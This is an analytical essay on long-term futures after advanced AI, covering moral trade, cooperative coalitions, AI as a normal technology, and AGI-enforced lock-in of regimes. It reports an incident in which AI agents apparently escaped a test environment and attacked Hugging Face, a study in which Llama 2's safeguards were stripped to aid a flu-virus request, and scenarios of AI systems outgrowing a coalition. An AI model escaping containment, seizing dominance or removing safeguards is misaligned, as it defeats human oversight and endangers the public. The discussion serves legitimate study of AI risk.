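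Two parties with different values might do better by creating something they both value than by dividing their resources. Suppose A cares only about bliss and B only about wisdom, and they share 100 units of resources. If they divide the resources equally, each gets 50 units. If they instead use all 100 to create minds that are 80% as blissful and 80% as wise as possible, each gets the equivalent of 80 units. Such mixtures are less likely to work when each side's ideal use of resources is very specific.

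Bargaining early could also help. While people still have ordinary needs, a group with unlimited ambitions can offer to meet those needs in return for distant resources. People also don't yet know what they would believe after long reflection, so they may be more willing to accept a fair procedure now than after they learn who would lose by it.

### When trade fails

Both sides must be able to rely on the agreement. Suppose A takes the nearby units now and promises B the distant ones later, but could break the promise and take everything. B gets 50 without a deal, 90 if A keeps the promise, and nothing if A breaks it, so B should accept only if the chance that A keeps it is above about 56%. Forethought expects superintelligence to make contracts that nobody can break, but whoever controls the system that enforces them could still abuse it.

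Trade also helps less when only a few people have power. Suppose one person in a hundred shares B's values. If everyone has equal power and B's side gets the best possible terms, it ends with 10.9. If ten people chosen at random hold all the power, there is a 90% chance that none of them shares B's values. B's side does very well in the remaining cases, but its average across all cases still falls to about 8.6, because extra power adds less once people have most of what they want. The ten would not be a random sample, and OscarD points out that people who seek power probably have worse values than average.

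A may want to ban B's activity everywhere. Suppose A loses 2 points for every unit B uses. The original deal lets B use 40 more units than an even split, so A loses 80 points, while its own gain from the deal is only 45.5. A smaller deal might suit both, but A has no need to offer one if it has a majority and can ban B's activity. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with bans on psychedelic drugs, which a minority values highly and which arguably do little harm to society.

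Trade serves the people who take part in it, so some of them must care about what is good overall if trade is to lead to a good future. If neither of two trading parties cares about digital minds, they might agree to fill the distant galaxies with miserable digital servants. Self-interest has made humanity far richer, though hardly anyone set out to enrich the whole world. It could also produce knowledge and happiness as by-products, but probably much less than people would produce if they valued these things for their own sake, just as a person who finds books useful will own fewer than one who wants as many as possible.

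### Why threats can be worse than no trade

Bargaining also lets one side gain by threatening to do what the other hates. Suppose that in the even split A could use one distant unit, worth 0.1 to A, to create suffering that B counts as a loss of 100. A demands 40 of B's units. If B gives them up, it keeps 10. If B refuses and A carries out the threat, B ends at −50. B would have had 50 if the two couldn't bargain. Refusing every threat might discourage people from making them, but B still suffers the full loss if A has already bound itself to carry out its threat.

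On some moral views, the future could be ruined even if only a few threats are carried out. If these threats use up 1% of all resources and good and bad count equally, they lower the value of the future by only 2 percentage points. If bad counts 100 times as much as good, they produce 100 points of bad while the remaining resources produce 99 points of good, so the future is worse than nothing.

MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore expect different results from trade on different moral views:

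| Moral view | A mostly-great future if some threats happen | If nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Value has an upper limit, and bad is subtracted from good before the limit applies | Likely, unless bad weighs much more than good | Likely |
| Value has an upper limit, and good and bad count separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| Twice the resources can always produce twice the value | Uncertain at best | Still doubtful |

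Preventing threats would help on most of these views, but it may be hard. Laws forbid blackmail and threats of violence, but no legal system rules out every threat that destroys value. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing to make them. Little public research addresses the problem, partly because publicizing how threats work might encourage people to make them.

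### Which futures matter most

Even if people with different values rarely converge, MacAskill and Moorhouse don't think the best plan is to gain as much power as possible for one's own values. They think two other possibilities are more likely than the common view that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AI. One is that almost nobody would converge, and the other is that a good share of humans, aliens and AI systems would converge under good conditions, because strong arguments or the nature of experience would draw them to the same view. They would act mainly on the assumption that this broad convergence is possible, because more of the value that people can affect lies in that scenario.

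They illustrate this with someone who holds a billionth of the world's power. If almost nobody converges, she might get a hundred-millionth of the value she could achieve with total control. Making herself a hundred times more powerful would raise this to a millionth. If broad convergence is possible instead, and a surviving civilization would achieve 10% of the best feasible value on average, she could do as much good by raising the chance of survival by one in a hundred thousand. They think a life's work could achieve more than that. The comparison assumes that the best future is worth about the same in both situations. It also doesn't apply to people who are already extremely powerful, whose ambitions matter most.

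In *All of CarlShulman's Comments + Replies*, Shulman gives a related reason to focus on worlds where others will get most things right. If the value of the future is the product of a hundred uncertain factors, improving one does not stop the others from ruining the result. MacAskill accepts this argument if there are a hundred factors, but not necessarily if there are five, and he suggests working on the last factor that society would otherwise get wrong.

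*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* doubts that trade deserves so much hope, because it matters only if some people, but not most, hold correct moral views and also have significant power. The post considers these conditions very specific. Trade matters in a wider range of cases than that suggests, since B needed only 5% of the resources in the example above to get more than half of what it wanted. But that result depended on A caring little about distant resources and on B getting excellent terms.

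The post also presents the essay as a reason to doubt that the future will be good on average. MacAskill sets aside the risk of vast suffering in his case for optimism, so his 5% to 10% figure does not answer this doubt. One commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* considers such suffering almost the default outcome. If the commenter is right, preventing threats and cruelty matters more than making good futures better.

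A questioner in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* accepts that the best futures are a small target but would stop aiming for them. The questioner thinks agreement is unlikely and trade faces serious obstacles, so people will probably miss the target either way. They would rather improve society so that it keeps moving towards better states and settles in one that is good and resilient, even if it is far from the best. MacAskill has a similar practical aim. He wants a society that can guide itself towards good outcomes, and he distrusts plans built on a narrow idea of the perfect future. The two approaches conflict if the state society settles in is so stable that people can't leave it when they discover something better.

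## The view that gradual steering can succeed

People who doubt that anyone can aim at the best future may still hope to steer with frequent small corrections, like the nudges that kept the marble near the ridge in the first toy equation. Some cautious optimists don't claim to know what the best future looks like, but they expect people to reach a good one by noticing problems and fixing them, as long as people keep the power to do so.

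*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates visions of a destination, such as a treaty that divides the galaxies between people and AI systems, from visions of a "generator", meaning conditions or processes that tend to produce good outcomes. One example of a generator is a society in which people live by different values and can leave any community they dislike. Generators suit people who don't yet know what to aim for, but they have to keep working. A right to leave, for example, needs an enforcer strong enough to restrain even a superintelligence, and nobody could leave that enforcer's reach.

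### How cooperation might come to pay better than conflict

People could lose the ability to steer in two ways. A small group or a single AI system could get so far ahead that it imposes its plans on everyone else. Or competition could gradually eliminate whatever doesn't give a competitive advantage, until nobody is steering, as in gradual disempowerment. Guarding against one of these outcomes can make the other more likely.

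Optimists propose a large coalition of people and AI systems that gains more from cooperating than any member could gain by fighting. It would need enough resources to defend itself and still let its members live well. The members would build it in stages, each of which depends on its own assumptions.

At the start, the coalition mainly needs time. This requires that AI improve gradually and that no company, state or AI system dominate the rest for some years. Several companies now take turns in the lead, which fits the second condition. But if the speed-up in AI research compounds, one of them could pull far ahead before the later stages begin.

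AI makes agreements cheaper. Many deals that would benefit everyone never happen because it costs too much to establish the facts, work out what each side wants, bargain, and check that everyone keeps their word. Suppose a factory's smoke costs 10,000 residents $30 each a year, or $300,000 in total, and a filter would cost $100,000 a year. The filter is worth buying, but if negotiating costs $50 per resident, the talks would cost $500,000 and nobody starts them. If AI representatives cut this to $1 per resident, the talks cost $10,000 and the deal leaves people $190,000 better off in total.

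This stage requires each AI representative to be loyal to the person it represents, and people to be able to check its work without redoing it. Making bargaining easier doesn't make the result fair. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents pay for the filter, and if the residents have a right to clean air, the factory pays. People who start with little would have little to bargain with. The same tools might also make threats easier to issue and to believe.

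The coalition next spends some of its gains on shared defences, such as screening DNA orders, detecting new diseases early, and writing software that engineers can prove to be secure. Markets provide too little of these because the benefits go to everyone, including those who don't pay. This stage assumes that defence can be made cheaper than attack, which may be true of computer security but not of engineered diseases.

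Abundance might also discourage attacks, since rich people have less to gain from seizing more, but this depends on what they want. Suppose a state owns 30% of the world's resources and could start a war that gives it an even chance of gaining everything or losing everything. If its satisfaction rises in proportion to what it owns, war is the better choice however rich the world becomes, because half of everything is more than 30%. Now suppose its satisfaction is x/(1 + x), where x is the amount it owns, so its satisfaction can never exceed 1. In a world with 1 unit of resources, its expected satisfaction is still slightly higher from war (0.25) than from peace (0.23). In a world with 100 units, its expected satisfaction is about 0.50 from war and 0.97 from peace.

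So abundance brings peace only among those whose wants have a limit, and a ruler who wants to be richer than his rivals has no such limit. Even rulers with limited wants might fight while the world is still poor, and *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* warns of a "last scramble" for position before abundance arrives. It adds that rival coalitions could both want something they can't divide, such as a holy site. The usual answer is a lottery, but someone would have to run it and make the loser accept the result.

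Finally, AI systems more powerful than any person must choose to stay in the coalition. Alignment would help, but the optimists don't rely on it alone. An AI could gain from trade, lose a great deal by attacking a well-defended coalition, and find unclaimed resources in space more easily than it could conquer the Earth. An AI that wanted to build a stronger successor would face its own alignment problem, so it might prefer to gain power through cooperation.

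These reasons get weaker as an AI gets stronger. They don't apply at all to one that could defeat everyone else combined, and the unclaimed resources would eventually run out, as Raymond Arnold argues. The coalition must therefore become strong before any member becomes strong enough to do without it.

### Fewer agents or better defences

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, offers two scenarios. In "Tool AI", people limit agents (AI systems that act on their own), much as Anthony Aguirre proposes. In "d/acc", short for "defensive acceleration" (the d can also stand for "decentralized"), people spread defensive technology as widely as possible. The programmer Vitalik Buterin coined the term "d/acc" in 2023.

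Tool AI guards mainly against the slow erosion of human control. A company that can't hand a whole department to agents still needs people to make decisions, so those people keep some bargaining power. But limiting agents does little to stop a human dictator, who could do great harm with obedient tools for surveillance and weapons design.

d/acc guards mainly against domination. A would-be conqueror would face secure computers, fast vaccines and many independent groups able to resist. It does much less about competition, since a company with perfect security can still lose its customers to a rival that has replaced its staff with agents.

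Combining the two scenarios looks attractive, and parts of them fit together easily. Screening DNA orders, for instance, doesn't require AI agents. But someone has to enforce a limit on agents, and enforcement gets harder as more people have powerful AI. Defenders may also want their own agents, because a person can't approve each response to an attack that unfolds in seconds.

### AI as a normal technology

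Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people can keep control of AI without drastic measures or technical breakthroughs. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world enormously, but over decades.

They separate the invention of AI methods from the building of useful products and the adoption of those products. They argue that sudden progress in methods doesn't bring sudden change, because the later steps have their own speed limits. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from it until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

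AI adoption is slowest where mistakes cause serious harm. AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but they took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to base its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

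Slow adoption gives people time to develop ways of controlling AI. Narayanan and Kapoor don't put much faith in making AI want the right things, or in having a person approve everything it does. Reviewers tend to start approving actions without checking them, and companies that review carefully lose to less careful ones. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods that engineers already use for other dangerous systems, such as auditing an AI before use, monitoring it for unusual behaviour, cutting it off automatically when it crosses a threshold, and giving it access only to what its task requires. They expect this kind of supervision to make up a growing share of human work.

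They also expect the market to favour well-controlled AI, because badly controlled AI makes costly mistakes. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo is ahead, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence. But they concede that the market did not reward safety in the same way in social media. People know whom to blame when a car crashes, whereas researchers still argue about whether recommendation algorithms harm their users.

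To counter misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means building defences throughout society rather than inside the AI. An AI asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from an attempt to steal passwords. Spam filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the theft whether a person or an AI wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because it concentrates power and leaves society unprepared when the restrictions fail.

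They acknowledge that their policy would be dangerous if they were wrong about AI. Spreading powerful models widely helps defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could release an uncontrollable superintelligence if it is not. They don't think a compromise between the two policies would work.

### How the argument has held up in 2026

The economic part of the argument still fits the broad figures. The journalist Derek Thompson examined it in May 2026 in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, an otherwise critical essay. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), sets out where he agrees with them. Economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had looked easy to automate. In a 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t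 All That Revolutionary* (Persuasion), Narayanan still expected the effects of AI to arrive over "decades, not months or years".

But these figures would look much the same in the early years of a faster transition. In Kulveit and colleagues' model, wages rise before they collapse. National statistics also reveal little about what happens inside AI companies, which can use a new model before anyone else does. METR recently measured a speed-up inside Anthropic, and the long delays in rebuilding factories and retraining workers are little evidence about changes of that kind.

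Narayanan and Kapoor reply that faster progress in methods matters less than it seems, because most benefits and harms come from using AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, calls it strange that many people warmed to their view after being disappointed by GPT-5. By the same reasoning, an impressive model doesn't refute it. Their list of main essays, *At a glance*, also includes one from August 2026 on the claim that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. They describe the evidence, which comes from two case studies, as early. If the result holds up, a large part of AI research still depends on people, but it gives little indication of how long this will last.

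Slow adoption does not protect against misuse, as Narayanan and Kapoor state in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. A criminal can use AI to attack a hospital years before the hospital adopts it. Their optimism about misuse depends on AI helping defenders more than attackers.

Narayanan and Kapoor find support for this in the history of computer security. Programs have been better than people at finding software flaws for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did because they had better access to their own systems and could fix what they found. Attackers did have the advantage for a time in the early internet, when teenagers brought down major websites. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could give attackers the advantage again, with schools, hospitals and power grids at particular risk.

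Restricting access would gain only a few months, they argue, because rivals and freely downloadable models soon catch up. AI has no bottleneck like the scarce material that nuclear weapons need. A few months would still help a hospital that has a security update ready, but much less if it has nobody to install the update.

Resilience is therefore a demanding policy, even if it sounds less drastic than a ban. Governments would have to fund defences, coordinate agencies and warn thousands of local organizations in time. Narayanan and Kapoor call the US record on this underwhelming. They had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support. They warn that governments that don't invest now may later resort to harsher, less effective measures. They show that moderate policies could work, but that record gives little reason to expect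 governments to carry them out well.

An incident in July 2026 also tested the claim that control stays possible. Fortune (2026) reported that AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI would have to behave well in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, so dangerous systems would fail early. But these agents did their damage while OpenAI was still testing them, and customers' caution about what they adopt can't prevent harm that happens before a product reaches them.

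Better isolation of the test environment, the kind of ordinary engineering Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, might have prevented the incident, so it doesn't prove that people can't control AI. But the incident does weaken their claim that companies will take enough care because carelessness is bad for business.

They also made two predictions that could test their view of AI's limits. They expect that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Progress on forecasting is fairly easy to measure. The persuasion prediction is harder to test, because they don't count getting people to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many would do willingly, and researchers can't ethically run an experiment that talks people into seriously harming themselves.

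### What wise optimism requires

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, is less confident that a defence will always exist. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he thinks that researchers will probably one day discover "recipes for ruin", instructions as cheap and simple to follow as those for the nuclear bomb in Bostrom's thought experiment. He expects superintelligence to bring that day closer. Some of these recipes might defeat every plausible defence, and the only protection against those would be not to develop the technology behind them.

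Nielsen still wants to be an optimist, because he thinks optimists build the future. He compares people who deny the danger to a cancer patient who "chooses optimism" and acts as though nothing were wrong. A wise optimist, in his view, accepts the diagnosis and works on the treatment. For technology, this means making safety grow as fast as power, which he calls "coceleration". The idea draws on Bostrom's older advice to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. The two Foresight scenarios each emphasize one half of that advice.

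Markets supply some kinds of safety well. Three de Havilland Comets, among the first commercial jets, crashed within a year. Airlines stopped buying them, and rival manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft. But markets do badly when the harm is slow, hard to see or spread over many people. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs. These were safer for the owner but damaged the ozone layer, and it took decades of research and an international treaty to get rid of them. Luck also helped, because DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had already spent years looking for substitutes and supported the change partly for that reason.

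Nielsen argues that much of the safety work inside AI companies resembles the switch from ammonia. Customers want AI that does what they ask and doesn't insult them, so companies work hard to provide it. Their success makes AI more popular and helps pay for stronger models, while the dangers to everyone else remain. Once companies know how to build a superintelligence that obeys good instructions, he expects others to build one that obeys bad ones.

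Nielsen cites a small experiment from the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group, in which participants openly asked two versions of Meta's Llama 2 model for help in obtaining the 1918 influenza virus. The ordinary version usually refused. A version the researchers had retrained to remove its restrictions gave some participants nearly all the key information they needed. Nielsen notes that the participants could have found this information elsewhere with more effort. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how easily safeguards can be removed than of how much the model helped.

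Taxing dangerous AI could make companies pay for the risks they create, but the rate would be hard to set. Even for carbon dioxide, estimates of the damage from a tonne went from about $50 under President Obama to less than $10 under President Trump, then to over $200 under President Biden. The danger from an AI model is much harder to price, because a model that looks harmless may have abilities nobody has found yet. Nielsen suggests starting with narrower taxes, such as one on security flaws.

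He also doesn't think a civilization can solve the problem once and for all. It must make each powerful new technology safe in turn, and a society of AI systems that had replaced people would have to do the same. If a civilization has a 99% chance of succeeding each time, it has about a 61% chance of getting through fifty such technologies. If AI produces five hundred in the same period, that chance drops below 1%. To get back to 61%, the civilization would need a 99.9% chance of succeeding each time, with a tenth of the time to prepare for each technology.

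Narayanan and Kapoor would support many of the measures Nielsen wants, and all three expect markets to fail when harm is hard to trace. But Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Nielsen about whether there are technologies that no amount of resilience could withstand. If such technologies exist, a civilization would sometimes have to prevent their development, which would raise the same problems of control as Bostrom's surveillance system.

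### The missing account of the transition

Describing a society that can correct its mistakes is easier than explaining how to get there. The main complaint in *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* is that positive visions "tend to lack a theory of transition". They leave out the years when AI is automating its own development, tools for cooperation are unfinished and nobody has secured power. The choices people make in those years may decide which future they get.

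David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, similarly concluded after the July 2025 workshop on the world after human-level AI that nobody had offered an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected. Two more workshops followed, in December 2025 and May 2026. The complaint about missing transitions dates from 2026, so at least the December workshop did not settle the question.

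The coalition path comes closest to an answer, because it sets out stages and gives a reason for their order. But it doesn't identify who would build the first tools for cooperation, or why a company with a growing lead would join. Tool AI requires a limit on agents before businesses come to depend on them. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately don't look beyond the next few decades. They argue that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but couldn't have predicted computers. Limiting the forecast this way is sensible if the transition takes decades, but it leaves people badly prepared if the transition takes five years.

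The toy landscape shows why speed matters so much when steering relies on correction. If AI makes everything in the first equation happen five times faster while people still correct course only once per time unit, a civilization that starts at 0.01 reaches 0.83 before anyone acts. By then it is most of the way to the valley floor, and a small nudge won't bring it back.

People could slow the technology or learn to correct course faster. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* favours more work on tools that help people establish facts and reach agreements, because they would be useful in nearly every good future it covers. Such tools could make correction much faster, but rivals would have to start using them while each still thinks it might win.

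## Whether any arrangement can be made to last

Managing the transition well matters in the very long run only if the resulting society lasts. How long a tyranny would last matters just as much. Past regimes have survived for only a tiny fraction of the time civilization may have left. Some researchers argue that AI could remove the reasons regimes end and make almost any regime permanent. Others reply that over such long periods even very rare events become likely, and one of them may undo whatever people arrange now.

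### Why past regimes fell

In the Forethought essay on path dependence, MacAskill lists historical purges to show how often rulers try to make their values permanent. The same cases show why rulers usually fail. Mary I of England burned Protestants at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. After she died, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed scores of Catholics. Stalin's Great Terror killed about a million people and removed all opposition within his party, but his successor denounced him in 1956, three years after his death. Pol Pot abolished religion in Cambodia after taking power in the mid-1970s, but a Vietnamese invasion drove him out in January 1979.

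Mary I of England and Stalin couldn't avoid death or choose what their successors would believe, and a stronger neighbour, Vietnam, overthrew Pol Pot. Other rulers fell because the people protecting them changed sides. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers ordered to put down protests joined the protesters instead, and the tsar abdicated within days.

The meaning of a creed can also change while everyone claims to be loyal to it. In 1896 the US Supreme Court ruled that racial segregation was compatible with the Constitution's promise of equal protection. In 1954 it ruled that segregated schools violated that promise, though the wording had not changed. By then the men who wrote it were long dead and could not explain what they had meant.

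One purge on MacAskill's list did achieve its aim. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. The Church had destroyed the sect for good, but it didn't keep the religious monopoly it had fought for. In the sixteenth century many people in the same region became Protestants.

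### How AI could remove the causes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly everything people can. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

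In MacAskill's version of the argument, a hegemon, such as a dominant country or a world government, wants to make its constitution permanent. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it. It then puts the AGI in charge of the country, or designs every military and police robot to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in unclear cases. The robots also watch for anyone building robots with other loyalties. The hegemon stores copies of the AGI in several places and, as the working AI systems learn and change, reloads the original to check that they still have the right goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever the Supreme Court has to interpret the US Constitution.

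The scheme deals with each of the causes above. The AGI doesn't die, its successors are copies, and the original settles disputes about meaning. The robots never join a protest, and a hegemon has no stronger neighbour.

Copies help a great deal if they fail independently. Suppose there are eleven copies, each with a 1% chance of corruption in a year, and once a year the system compares them and restores the majority version. The majority is wrong only if at least six copies are corrupted in the same year, which has a chance of less than one in two billion. But if there is also a one in 10,000 chance each year that an attacker or a shared flaw corrupts all of them, the arrangement lasts about 10,000 years on average, no matter how many more copies are added.

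The argument is about what AGI would make possible under demanding conditions. Someone must be able to give an AGI exactly the goal they intend, which MIRI doubts anyone will manage soon. If MIRI is right, no government could make its constitution permanent this way, though an AI with the wrong goals might use the same methods to preserve those goals. The AGI must also control enough force to defeat any rebellion and be protected from outsiders. A single country could set up such a system within its borders, but the system would last indefinitely only if that country became the hegemon or kept a stable share of world power.

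Rivals could also bind each other by treaty. Two countries would agree that every military and police AI on both sides must enforce the treaty, and each would inspect the other's systems to check that they do. These inspections would require a much better understanding of what goes on inside neural networks than anyone has today. If the treaty worked, both sides could avoid a war or a long economic conflict, so they might want such a treaty even if they disliked each other's values.

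### Permanent rulers, designed citizens and claims on space

MacAskill describes several other ways an arrangement could become permanent without depending on a constitution. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or train an AI to imitate him closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing would also let the first people to hold power after the transition keep it indefinitely.

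Rulers could also design the people they rule. In *The Handmaid's Tale*, much of the population secretly hates the regime, so the regime has to watch and punish them. A regime that chose its citizens' preferences before creating them would not need to do this. Most new minds will probably be AI systems, whose preferences are designed, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too.

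A society's values could freeze even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances mainly because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views. If moral progress works the same way, it depends on new minds forming their own opinions. A democratic society that gave every new mind the moral beliefs of its time, even with the best intentions, would lose this source of progress.

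People might make their own convictions permanent. A believer could make his faith immune to evidence, or someone could prove her loyalty to a party by making it irrevocable. Social pressure could spread the practice beyond extremists, with communities expecting members to adopt an unshakeable horror of views they find unacceptable. Some preferences are self-sustaining, because a person who wants to obey a teacher, and wants to keep wanting this, has no reason to undo the change.

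Other developments would reduce the shocks that upset rulers' plans. Better forecasting and technology would let rulers prepare for floods and epidemics and avoid many of their own mistakes. If a civilization ever discovered nearly everything there is to discover, no new invention would overturn the existing order.

Control of territory in space could also last, because if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims one first can keep it. Under a "finders keepers" rule, the strongest groups at the time of settlement would hold almost all resources from then on, while an auction would favour the richest. Owners might later trade some stars, but the first division would still shape the final one. MacAskill thinks settlement could happen surprisingly soon after an explosion in AI capabilities, because sending small, fast probes to every star system in the galaxy, and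 to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output.

The race could be decided within the solar system. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* notes that the solar system offers about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight reaching Earth. A country or company that captured this energy first could turn a temporary lead in technology into permanent superiority without fighting anyone. The claim about star systems is more speculative because it requires defence to stay easier than attack permanently, whereas castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found ways to overcome them.

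Rulers wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", where leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to become secure for another twenty, then forty, and so on. The risk of failure has to shrink from one stage to the next. If each stage has a 10% chance of failure, the leaders have a 35% chance of getting through ten stages, or about 10,000 years. If the chance of failure starts at 10% and halves at each stage, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

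Most of these methods would work equally well for good and bad values. An AGI could enforce a bill of rights or the doctrine that a ruling family is divine, and a slaveholding society could defend a star system as easily as any other society could. Treaties are a partial exception, since both signatories have to expect a benefit, but the signatories may still agree to something terrible for those who don't sign, such as digital minds. Some of the methods mainly suit tyrants, since a society that values independent thought can hardly fill itself with citizens designed to agree. MacAskill also expects the people most likely to become world dictators to be unusually sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic.

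### How chance can erase what people do now

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2019), the philosopher Christian Tarsney examines the opposite possibility, that nothing people do now will make a lasting difference. He calls the argument "Weak Attractors". Suppose people can make some good state, such as just political institutions, much more likely a hundred years from now. If societies tend to enter and leave that state over time, the same efforts may hardly change its probability a million years from now. A state is a weak attractor if the world doesn't stay in it for long.

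Tarsney calls the events that erase an effect "exogenous nullifying events", and they come in two kinds. If people prevent human extinction this century, a later war or plague might kill everyone anyway. If they fail, another intelligent species might evolve or arrive from space and build a civilization in humanity's place. After either event, it no longer matters whether the original effort succeeded. "Exogenous" means only that the event's probability doesn't depend on that effort, so a war in which a civilization destroys itself still counts.

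If events that would end an effect arrive at a constant rate r per year, the chance that the effect lasts t years is e^(−rt). At a rate of one in a thousand per year, the effect has about a 0.005% chance of lasting 10,000 years. At one in a million per year, it has a 99% chance.

To see how much this matters, Tarsney compares two ways of spending a million dollars. One is to give it to people in extreme poverty, which he values at 3,000 years of healthy life. The other is to spend it on reducing the risk of extinction. The value of the second option is

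p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the increase in the chance that civilization survives the next thousand years, and v(t) is the value a surviving civilization produces each year after that. The integral adds up this value, weighting later years less because the effect is less likely to have lasted that long.

Tarsney deliberately chooses a very low p. He assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. In one version of the model, people stay on Earth and produce 6 billion years of healthy life annually. In the other, they start settling space a thousand years from now at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports 300 million people on average. The table's last two columns show the money's value as a multiple of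 what it would achieve if given to the poor.

| Nullifying events per year (r) | Chance that the effect lasts 10,000 years | If people stay on Earth | If they settle other stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.00004 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 0.0004 | 11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 0.004 | 111,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 0.04 | 158 million |

On Earth, cutting r to a tenth makes the effect last ten times as long, which multiplies its value by ten. With space settlement, the same cut can multiply the value by 10,000, because the settled volume grows with the cube of time.

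Reducing extinction risk is the better use of the money if r is below about 0.00018 with space settlement, or below 0.00000004 without it. The published version, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023), compares this with a stronger alternative, public health programmes that provide 10,000 years of healthy life for the same money. This lowers the thresholds to about 0.000135 with space settlement and 0.000000012 without it, according to Thornley's *Summary* of the paper for the Global Priorities Institute.

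Tarsney is fairly confident that r is below one in a hundred, and he can't rule out values so small that they would hardly matter before the last stars burn out. He puts the threshold for a civilization that settles space towards the high end of the plausible range, so extinction prevention probably passes. The threshold for an Earthbound civilization is much harder to meet, though it depends heavily on the low value of p. If a million dollars could reduce the risk by one in ten billion, and a future Earth supported a hundred times as much value as today's, r would only have to be below 0.006.

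Uncertainty about r also raises the chance that an effect will last. Suppose r is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in a million per year. An effect would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 10,000 years at the average of the two rates. But its actual chance is about 50%, because it will almost certainly last if the lower rate is correct. The longer an effect has lasted, the more likely r is to be low.

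The same reasoning can give enormous weight to remote possibilities. Thornley describes someone who thinks there is a one in a thousand chance of space settlement. If it happens, this person thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that r is at most one in a million, and a one in a million chance that an average star supports at least 10²⁵ lives. On these estimates, preventing extinction is more than a hundred billion times better than public health. Many people distrust decisions that depend on such tiny chances of huge benefits. Tarsney concludes that the challenge is serious but not fatal, and suggests that people should perhaps plan for thousands or millions of years rather than billions or trillions.

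His example concerns only whether a civilization exists. In the 2019 draft, he suspects that improvements to institutions or values are easier to undo, and easier to achieve later if people fail now, so r may be much higher for these improvements. He also warns of "neutral attractors". For example, a large interstellar civilization might last for a very long time while its norms shifted unpredictably between good and bad. People today could then affect whether it exists but not how good it is.

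### What it would take to make r small enough

Tarsney treats the rate r as a fact about the world, while Finnveden and colleagues in effect propose to lower it by design. Their proposal has to address every major cause of failure, because the rates of the separate causes add up. If six independent causes would each bring down a regime once in a thousand years on average, the regime would last an average of 167 years. Removing five of them would extend this only to a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the combined rate of all remaining causes must be below about 0.7 per million years.

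Some of those causes may be unknown. Tarsney points out that nobody 200 years ago could have imagined nuclear war, engineered diseases or AI as threats to humanity. MacAskill answers that such surprises end once there is nothing left to discover. A regime would have to survive until then, and even afterwards it could encounter aliens.

History can't show that r, the annual risk of collapse, is small enough. The US Constitution has been in force for almost 240 years, but a constitution with a 1% chance of collapse each year would last that long about one time in eleven. A single regime would have to survive for three million years before its record alone could show, with 95% confidence, that its annual risk is below one in a million.

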